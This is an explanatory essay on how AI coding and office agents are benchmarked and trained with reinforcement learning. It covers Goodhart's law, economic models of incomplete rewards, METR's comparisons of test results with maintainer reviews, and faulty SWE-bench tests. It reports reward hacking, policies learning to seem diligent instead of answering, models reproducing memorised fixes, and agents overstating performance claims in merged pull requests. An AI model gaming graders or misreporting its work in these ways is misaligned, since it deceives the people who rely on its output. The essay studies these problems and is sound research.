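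Their account provides some support for using benchmarks as a proxy. Prime Intellect, which offers to pay for new environments, lists some based on well-known benchmarks. But private training sets are probably far larger than the public collections. An employee of an environment company estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, about seven times as many as the 43 benchmarks contain. Some of the money would pay for the environments, but many tasks cost less than $2,000.

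The public benchmarks are a small sample of the tasks agents might practise on, and an older one in fields where purchases of training environments have only recently grown quickly. The growth in office tasks suggests that the training mix is becoming broader than the benchmark mix. The interviews support the view that coding gets a great deal of attention, but they don't include shares by field, and developers also make many environments themselves. The interviews therefore can't confirm that training over-represents coding by a factor of 13, or even 6.

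### Whether easy checking explains the mix

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark makers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. This fits what environment builders say about their customers. But Wang and colleagues did not measure how easy results are to verify in each field, so they could not test whether this predicts the number of tasks.

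Other causes would produce much the same pattern. OccuBench, a benchmark of 100 professional scenarios, is based on the premise that earlier benchmarks could cover only the few fields with public environments, according to its abstract on OpenTrain AI. Much software is open to anyone, but a law firm's files are confidential. OccuBench uses language models to simulate the software that professionals use. If a lack of public environments were the main obstacle, such simulations would broaden the mix even if grading stayed as hard. The mix could also favor coding because benchmark makers tend to know programming well and customers pay for coding agents.

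Office work is over-represented, perhaps because a program can often check whether an agent has updated the right customer record. It may also be because office software is relatively easy to copy and companies have plenty of routine work for it. A proper test would rate how easily tasks in each field can be checked, then see whether those ratings still predicted benchmark coverage after controlling for how digital the work is, how much public data exists and how much demand there is. Management would be a useful case because it is highly digital and well paid, but its goals are often ambiguous and its results can take a long time to appear.

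Another objection is that the benchmarks' concentration on code may do less harm than the ratio suggests because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, software is useful in many occupations. An analyst can use a script to clean data, or an engineer to run a simulation. The labels do not always capture this. Building a music recommendation system, for instance, could count as media work or computing, and human annotators and the language model sometimes disagreed on such cases. Some of the 45% is therefore practice that benefits people in other fields. Whether coding skill carries over to tasks that require no code is a separate question.

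### Employment, wages, current use and wanted use

How skewed the mix appears depends on what it is compared with. Employment is a reasonable comparison if the concern is how many people's jobs agents neglect, but it includes physical work and doesn't show how much of a job an agent could usefully do. Wages are a better guide to economic value, and they strengthen the case that management is neglected. But wages measure what employers pay for work, which can differ greatly from what employers would gain by giving that work to an agent.

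Current use reflects choices that people actually make. A company that wants to serve its existing customers better could sensibly match its training to their requests. But current use is the weakest comparison for judging verifiability bias, because the bias may have shaped what people use agents for.

Wanted use is the part of their work that people say they would like to delegate. Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* measures this by asking workers, and a benchmark released in May 2026 uses the paper's database to select tasks that professionals want agents to do. The answers depend less directly on what today's agents are good at. They still need careful interpretation, because people may not ask for help they have never seen an agent give, or may want to keep tasks that their employers would rather automate.

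The best comparison would be with the work people want agents to do, limited to work an agent could do on a computer and weighted by the hours it takes and what those hours cost. That would come closest to the tasks that "matter most" in the definition of verifiability bias. The figures on employment, wages and use each measure only part of this. They are strong evidence that agent benchmarks neglect management and legal work, but weaker evidence that coding gets too much attention, because demand for coding agents is clearly high.

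### Benchmarks with a broader mix

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, is the broadest benchmark in Wang and colleagues' collection. Its 220 tasks cover 11 of the 23 domains (47.8%) and 24 of the 41 skills (58.5%). The 43 benchmarks together cover 13 domains and 35 skills.

GDPval scores an agent by comparing its output with an industry expert's work. This requires no answer key, so the benchmark can include work that a program could not check. But comparisons by people are too slow for training. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model at GDPval's launch was Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6% of its outputs as good as the experts' work or better. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so this score is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

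The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, uses real projects that clients paid for on freelance platforms. An agent has to complete the whole project to a professional standard. The best agents succeeded less than 5% of the time, according to HRD's undated article *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. That figure may also be well out of date. The gap between the two benchmarks' scores does not measure progress, because one tests whether an agent can match an expert on a single task and the other tests whether it can deliver a whole project that a client would pay for.

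A benchmark can cover the right occupations and still leave out part of the work. GDPval supplies each task with reference files chosen by an expert, so the agent doesn't have to find them. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much this helps. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from real records and had two experts turn events from its history into eight tasks with a total of 72 grading criteria. In half of the 192 runs, the agent received only the files one of the experts had selected, typically about nine. In the other half, it could see everything an employee in its role could see, which came to 775 files for some roles.

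The agents met 76.7% of the criteria when they were given the files experts had selected, and 68.0% when they were given the full set. The size of this difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points, and all eight tasks came from a single company. The reason for it is clearer, because agents read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria when an expert had picked the files, but for only 72.8% when they had to search for it. Once they had found the evidence, they did about equally well in both settings. This fits the earlier finding that agents struggle to gather information, and the models tested here were much newer, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

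Swapping one expert's selection of files for the other's changed the pass rate on the same task by 6.6 points on average. Grok 4.6 gained about twice as much from the curated files as the other two models did, which cut Claude Opus 5's lead over it from 14.2 points to 7.7.

The grader may also check less than the task requires. Hua and colleagues examined the tests for all 25 public tasks in one part of APEX-SWE, a software benchmark that involves connecting different services. In 13 of these tasks, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. One task requires a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Its six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the original list.

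## When rewarding measured qualities harms unmeasured ones

The tests for the upload script do not reward accurate records, but it is less clear whether training on those tests would make the records worse. An unchecked quality could decline, stay the same, or improve along with the measured ones.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Formal models are more specific about when optimising a measure does harm.

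### Employees with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to focus on the basic skills tested.

In the model, an employee divides effort among several tasks and bears a personal cost for that effort. The employer benefits from all the tasks but has only noisy measures of performance, and may have none for some tasks. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, weighing expected pay against the cost of effort and the risk of an uncertain income. The employer anticipates this choice when setting the bonus.

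Suppose that tests measure basic skills but nothing measures thinking skills. If the teacher still puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate is:

> bonus rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + allowance for risk)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much a little more effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much a little more effort on thinking skills raises the cost of further effort on them. C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is therefore the effort the teacher withdraws from thinking skills for each extra unit spent on basic skills. The allowance for risk grows with the noise in the test scores and with the teacher's dislike of an uncertain income.

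If an extra hour is worth 3 on basic skills and 2 on thinking skills, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking skills, the net value of an extra hour on basic skills is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. The bonus for test scores should therefore be a third smaller than if the two tasks were independent. If an hour on thinking skills were worth more than 6, the net value would be negative, and rewarding test scores would do more harm than good.

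All this assumes that the tasks compete for effort, which makes C₁₂ positive. If work on basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the subtraction becomes an addition. With the same numbers, the top line is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The employer should then reward test scores more strongly, because doing so also improves thinking skills.

Tasks compete most strongly for a worker's effort when the worker finds an hour on one exactly as burdensome as an hour on the other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care or courtesy. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all effort into it. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This result depends on the assumption that people willingly do some work without a bonus and will divide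 it as the employer prefers.

### Agents with an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a similar result without assuming that the agent dislikes effort. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes, and people are better off when any attribute increases. The agent maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so the agent can't increase them all indefinitely.

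Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being. The same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

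Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could raise the proxy by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resource to increase a rewarded one. This happens even though the proxy does not penalise the omitted attributes.

The minimum may be tolerable, so this theorem alone does not imply disaster. A second theorem gives the conditions under which value falls below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either unattainable or worse than that level, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns help satisfy the first condition, because further gains in the rewarded attributes eventually stop making up for losses elsewhere. The second condition often fails for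 a code repair, since even ugly code has some value if it fixes the fault. The first theorem is therefore more relevant to most of the tasks agents practise.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent repairing the Astropy error puts effort t into correctness, which the tests measure, and effort q into readability, which they don't. Its total budget is 1, so t + q = 1, and the value of the repair is:

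> value = √t + √q

The square roots represent diminishing returns. An even split gives √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41, the highest possible value. If the grader rewards only t, the best policy under that reward puts the whole budget into correctness, and the value falls to 1. Moving 1% of the budget back to readability would raise the value to 1.09, because the first bit of readability adds far more than the last bit of correctness.

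A bigger budget does not correct the imbalance. With a budget of 2 and a reward only for t, the value is √2, or 1.41 again, compared with 2 for an even split. A policy that became twice as productive during training but put all its effort into passing tests would be no more useful than the balanced policy it started as. The developer might not notice this, because its test results would improve throughout.

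A real policy may not abandon readability completely. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the employee model to AI agents and let the policy keep some of the designer's priorities. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how strongly the grader drives behaviour. In the example, the policy acts as if it were maximising √t + (1 − λ)√q, so q = (1 − λ)² × t. At λ = 0.5 it devotes 80% of its budget to correctness and 20% to readability, for a value of 1.34. At λ = 0.9 readability gets only 1%. Fairly strong priorities from earlier training could prevent most of the loss, while weak ones would make little difference.

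### When readability is a by-product

Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", because in their model the agent always puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities. They assume that the agent has a fixed budget of effort and that each quality improves only through effort aimed at it. But finding the real cause of a fault can lead to a simpler repair, in which case work on correctness improves readability too.

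Suppose each unit of t also improves readability as much as k units of q. The value becomes √t + √(q + k × t). The table compares training a policy only on tests to dividing the same budget in the best possible way.

| By-product (k) | Value if only tests count | Best possible value | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 2% |
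| 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0% |

Even a small by-product removes most of the loss, because the first improvements in readability are worth the most. Above a k of about 0.38 the loss disappears, because work on correctness then produces so much readability that separate effort on readability is no longer worthwhile. The distortion can therefore disappear well before the link between the two qualities is perfect, whereas Wang and Huang say that imperfect links only reduce it. The theorem on omitted attributes does not apply either, because the agent can't cut readability below k × t without giving up some correctness.

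The same point weakens their argument that agents with more tools must become harder to grade. They count each pair of interacting tools as at least one more quality to check. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so grading effort that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the pairs. This matters less if checking a few outcomes also improves many of the interactions. A grader that returned √t + √q as a single number would lead the policy to the even split, contrary to their claim that a single overall score covers only one quality, however sophisticated the grader. It is difficult to build a grader that responds to every important quality, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that omissions are routine. Reward designers, like people who draft contracts, fail to foresee some circumstances, find others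 too difficult to specify, and have no workable way to measure the rest.

### Telling the two cases apart

Whether two qualities compete or complement each other is something developers can test.

| Observation | If they compete | If they complement each other |
|---|---|---|
| Readability during training on tests alone | Falls below its starting level | Rises with the pass rate |
| Passing and failing attempts at the same task | Passing code is less readable | Passing code is more readable |
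| Effect of also rewarding readability | Pass rate falls | Pass rate holds steady or rises |

A developer can compare the readability of passing and failing attempts before training. GRPO reinforces whatever goes along with passing, so the difference roughly predicts whether readability will rise or fall. If there is no difference, the two qualities may be unrelated, in which case training on tests has no consistent effect on readability.

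*DeepSeek-R1* reports an experiment with a reward for keeping to one language, using a 7-billion-parameter model that tended to mix languages in its reasoning. The mixing got gradually worse during reinforcement learning without the reward. When the reward was added, consistency held steady, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores fell slightly. This fits mild competition between language consistency and coding performance, though it is a single experiment on a small model.

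*Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) found a similar trade-off in code without retraining the models. It steered them towards readable code by altering their internal activity, and correctness declined as the steering became stronger. With settings chosen to limit the decline, three models lost between 0.28% and 0.95% in correctness. The steering may have reduced correctness by disturbing the models, rather than by making the code more readable. Comparing test results with human reviews of the same code is a more direct way to check for the trade-off.

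There is also evidence that training can neglect unmeasured qualities without harming them much. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models against imperfect reward models and used two stronger reward models as the standard for true quality. The training reward kept rising while true quality levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers attribute the small size of the decline to a penalty on drifting from the original model. When they loosened the penalty in one exploratory run, true quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under two tighter settings.

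This average concealed larger changes in particular qualities. Neither reward model checked facts, but one gave higher scores to replies that seemed diligent, and policies trained against it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Correct answers to plain factual questions fell from 41% to 21% for one policy and from 35% to 2% for the other, because a reply that only explains where to look doesn't answer the question. The policies' tendency to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user changed little, and neither reward model gave extra reward for it.

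### How a language model differs from an employee

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that employees have their own preferences, whereas an AI agent gets its goal from its designer. A language model does not get tired, prefer leisure or need compensation for a risky income, so the cost of effort in the economic model has no direct counterpart. A conflict can still arise when the reward differs from what the designer wants, but measured and unmeasured qualities compete only if something other than effort is scarce.

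Output length may be one source of conflict between measured and unmeasured qualities. An agent with a token limit on its rollout can't use the same tokens to tidy code and to run more tests. But clear code is often shorter, so making code readable doesn't always use more tokens. The conflict is clearer in report writing, where a rubric that rewards only completeness encourages the policy to sacrifice concision.

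The training signal is also limited. When every repair in a group passes, training misses the chance to reward readability, even if improving it would require no tradeoff with the pass rate. The two can also compete, because changes that raise the pass rate may use up much of the drift that the penalty allows, leaving less for changes that improve readability.

A policy's habits from pretraining are like the work that employees do without a bonus. For example, a policy may use sensible variable names because it learned from human code that had them, even though no test rewards them. These habits can persist if they don't affect the score, or erode if they lower it. Unlike an employee, who can go back to careful work as soon as the employer withdraws a bonus, a policy keeps what it has learned until further training changes it.

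The economists' remedies therefore need adapting. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to do less reinforcement learning on the incomplete score, or to penalise drift more heavily. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, though they doubt this is possible when both qualities belong to the same piece of work. A second model could tidy up a repair, but it would still need a way to learn what good code looks like.

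Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as training proceeds. They prove that small steps improve true value if the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, and if the agent reduces other attributes only to increase the ones in the proxy. In the worked example, a policy that had put all its resources into correctness would next need a reward for readability. Someone would have to notice that readability had suffered, because this would not show up in the test scores.

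## What tests miss in software work

Researchers have looked for such faults by asking people to review code that had already passed its tests. The reviewers rejected a large share of it, often for poor style, poor documentation or missing tests. It is harder to show that training on tests caused these faults.

### How tests grade a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from pull requests, which are changes that developers propose for review. Each one fixed a reported issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects and came with tests for the fix. As in the Astropy example, a patch must pass the tests that used to fail without breaking those that already passed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix but can't see the tests.

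Tests that the agent writes don't affect its grade. In its own runs of the benchmark, Epoch AI tells the model not to change the existing tests (*SWE-bench Verified*). Otherwise the model might sensibly rename a method and update the tests to match, then fail because the original tests still use the old name.

A patch that passes can still fall short in several ways:

- Scope: it changes files that have nothing to do with the issue.
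- Readability: the next developer will struggle to follow it.
- Documentation: it adds an option without explaining it to users.
- Project conventions: it formats code, names things or handles errors differently from the rest of the project.
- Tests for the new code: it includes none, so a later change could bring the fault back without anyone noticing.

### METR's reviews of agents' patches

In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with its own manual review of agents' patches. The tasks were 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each one. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts (95% interval ±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged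 that none could be merged into the project as submitted.

Only 4 of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so the test results and the reviewers' verdicts differed on those four. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. The table gives the share of patches with each kind of problem.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
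|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests were far more likely to do the core job, but they weren't clearly better in other respects. If that pattern held in a larger sample, training on tests would have no consistent effect on documentation or formatting. But one column covers only four patches, so each patch changes its percentages by 25 points. The two projects are also large and mature, and have stricter standards than many others.

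METR ran a much larger comparison in March 2026, this time with maintainers, the developers who decide what enters a project. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench that OpenAI had screened for faulty tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR had not told the agents to write tests, so it asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones.

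Maintainers can disagree about good work too. METR therefore mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the results for the agents:

> adjusted merge rate = share of agents' patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

Before the adjustment, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points. These gaps imply that about 57.6% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 22.7%. The adjustment divides each share by the corresponding share for human patches. Maintainers would merge 68% of human patches, so the merge share rises to about 33.4%. All human patches pass the tests, so the test share doesn't change. By this reckoning, about 11 of the original 35 points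 reflect how strict the maintainers were with everyone.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from an agent as one from a person. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. If that made them more lenient, 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller than 24.2 points. Ignoring missing tests, however, makes the measured gap smaller than the true one, because it spared the agents a requirement that the projects normally enforce.

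The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. The maintainers also could not run the automatic checks they normally rely on, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025, several releases behind current models.

The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

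### Whether training on tests caused the gap

In a 2025 study, METR raised the possibility that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes agents better at the parts of the job that programs can grade than at the rest. The theory of omitted qualities would predict such a gap if passing tests and writing clean code compete. But the gap could also appear because agents weren't told what the project expected, because they lacked background that maintainers have, or because maintainers have personal tastes.

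Taste explains part of the gap, as the treatment of the human patches shows. METR also thinks better prompts would probably resolve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards, though it did not test this. The 24.2 points are therefore an upper limit on what training could explain in this sample, unless the adjustment is off.

The differences between models are more informative. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose. On many issues, the newer model's patches passed tests that the older model's had failed, but the code was poor, as we would expect if training had improved only the tested part of the work. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the improvement was mostly in code quality. The number of patches that passed the tests and went to the maintainers rose only from 60 to 63. We would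 not expect this improvement in quality if training on tests steadily came at the expense of it.

GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, almost the same number, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Something besides the tests must therefore affect code quality. It could be the code a model saw in pretraining, training on human preferences, or an extra reward for quality like the one Xiaomi uses to distinguish between passing solutions. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish enough about their training to determine which.

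These results fit a weaker form of the bias claim better than the simple one. Training on tests does not necessarily make code worse, but tests alone do not ensure good code, so developers who want it need some other way to get it. METR compared only finished models, so its results cannot establish the cause. That would require training copies of one model with and without a reward for quality and having maintainers review the code each produces.

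### Newer models and stricter graders

If agents write unmergeable code mainly because they don't know a project's rules, telling them the rules should help. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark whose prompts include each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. Their employer, Cognition, released it in June 2026. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents. It keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking its claim that FrontierCode accepts far fewer wrong solutions than SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

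More than 20 maintainers wrote the original 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and less important criteria for quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

The graders cover most of the qualities that SWE-bench doesn't measure. A program checks scope by counting the files and lines that the patch changes. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on faulty code hasn't detected the fault. A judge model assesses readability and adherence to conventions. Another language model can adapt the hidden tests to the agent's function names, so that a good solution doesn't fail just because it uses different names.

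In one task, the agent must create a function that prints warnings and use it wherever the project prints a message beginning with "warning:". Some messages run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a developer later changes the function to write to a file, the first line of each message will go there and the rest will not. The maintainer treated this design weakness as a blocker, though an agent could reasonably read the instruction as covering only the lines that begin with "warning:".

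At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Scores have risen since. Cognition has revised the benchmark twice, and its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, gives results for newer models on both revised versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
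| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The rise in scores since June can be measured only roughly because the scoring rules also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that in version 1.1 a run scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online. Stricter design standards only partly explain the drop in scores from version 1.1 to 2.0, because the reference solutions in 2.0 also change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Six models that scored within 8 points of each other on version 1.1 are more than 20 points apart on version 2.0.

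FrontierCode scores can't show whether METR's 24-point gap has narrowed, because they are not merge rates and a zero can simply mean that the code did not work. They do indicate that written guidelines are not enough to make current agents' work reliably mergeable. Explicit instructions also seem insufficient for test writing. METR's agents were not asked for tests, but in one set of 90 tasks in Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, the agents' only job is to write missing tests for real projects. The best models scored below 45% on that set at release.

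### Building on code that agents wrote

Reviewers predict whether code will be hard to maintain, and their predictions can be checked by having someone extend the code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method called CodeThread. They took tasks from four software benchmarks, removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewrites that passed the existing tests but did not already solve the benchmark's issue. An agent then tried to resolve that issue twice, once starting from the rewritten code and once from the human original.

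The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on each of the four benchmarks, which makes 16 comparisons. Agents resolved fewer issues when they built on agent code in 12 comparisons, more in three, and the same number in one. The largest fall was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The clearest exception was a gain of 6.2 points for Claude on FeatBench, but that comparison had only 16 tasks, so the gain was one extra success.

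Standard measures of complexity and length did not explain why the human code was easier to extend. The best predictor in the code was a difference in how the two versions checked inputs or handled errors. For instance, the human version might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version substitutes a default. Among cases where only one starting point led to success, the odds that it was the human code were 83% higher when the versions differed in this way. But the full statistical model explained little of the variation, and a judge model traced the failing test to one of these differences in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

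These changes illustrate a quality that went unchecked, since the existing tests passed either way. But the human code had an advantage unrelated to maintainability. The developers wrote the hidden tests to fit their own code, including its error handling, and the models may have seen that code and its eventual fix during training. The difference may therefore partly reflect how closely the agent's code resembles the original. Patel and colleagues also tested only agents as the next developer, so the results don't show how people would fare.

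### What happens to agents' code after merging

A project's later history can reveal faults that both the tests and the reviewers missed. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines of code that agents and people added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits altered or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as human lines, but they made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (95% interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones.

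Agents' contributions triggered 14% more security warnings per line from an automatic scanner than human contributions did, and 51% more of the most serious kind. Agents' code needed more maintenance relative to human code in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, about 6% more for each additional 10 percentage points. This is consistent with reviewers catching problems that tests miss, though projects that skip review may be less careful in other ways.

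The 49% figure may not hold under other ways of measuring. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied the methods of five such studies to their own data, 854,139 lines from 215 repositories. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference within repositories. But their result on corrective changes depended on how they identified bug-fix commits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their labels did match a person's closely (0.94) in a check of 100 commits.

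Results also varied by agent. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The result for Devin, which works more independently, depended mainly on the statistical method. Rahman and colleagues found that its code seemed to need changing sooner in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent, but in only 3 that allowed for similarities within a repository. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because developers may leave a line alone when it works well or when they are afraid to touch it.

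Merging is also an imperfect standard. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests in which agents claimed to make software faster. They reran 30 merged pull requests, all of which included changes to tests. Only 18 delivered the claimed improvement, while three fell short of it and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The maintainers had apparently accepted some claims without measuring them, so even a grader that perfectly imitated maintainers would reward some patches that don't deliver the claimed improvement.

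### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. In 2024, OpenAI had developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. For 61.1% of them, at least one developer reported that the tests might fail a valid solution. In one task, a library ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning that the setting would be removed, in the exact wording the library's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI discarded such tasks, and the 500 that remained after screening became SWE-bench Verified.

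Many faults remained after the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and serious faults turned up in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed. Still, it implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty, even if the rest are sound.

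OpenAI found that 35.5% of the audited tasks had what it calls narrow tests, which require one particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function named "get_annotation" that the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem but uses a different name fails. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for things the issue did not request. One of these tasks describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two.

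METR's maintainers saw far fewer cases of valid patches failing the tests. They reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. The two results are compatible, because a patch that fails unfair tests can also be wrong. METR's sample was also small and did not focus on the hardest tasks. Correcting for the rate of wrongly rejected patches barely changed METR's results.

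A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not clearly specify, and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI also got Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to discredit a benchmark that can make its rivals look good, but the company reported the same problem in its own models.

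OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Most of the faults were again strict tests or vague prompts, but some tests were too lenient. Human reviewers named low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

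Developers can build training tasks from pull requests in the same way, but sets with thousands of tasks are unlikely to get six reviewers for each one. If a few attempts happen to use the name that a narrow test requires, training reinforces the guess and discourages equally good solutions. Wide tests could do more specific harm. Rewarding a policy only when it fixes two extra faults that nobody mentioned could teach it to go beyond its instructions, when maintainers want it to stay within scope.

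## What final-state checks miss in web and desktop tasks

Web and desktop tasks rarely come with a test suite, so their graders usually inspect the state the agent leaves behind. A final-state check can confirm that an order has the right address but miss damage elsewhere in the shop. Comparisons with human judgment show that these checks also reject many successful runs.

### How the check works

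Every attempt has to begin from the same known state, so software first resets the website or desktop. The agent then works until it stops or reaches a step limit. Finally, a script written for that task collects evidence and compares it with what the task's author expected. The evidence is usually of one or more of these kinds:

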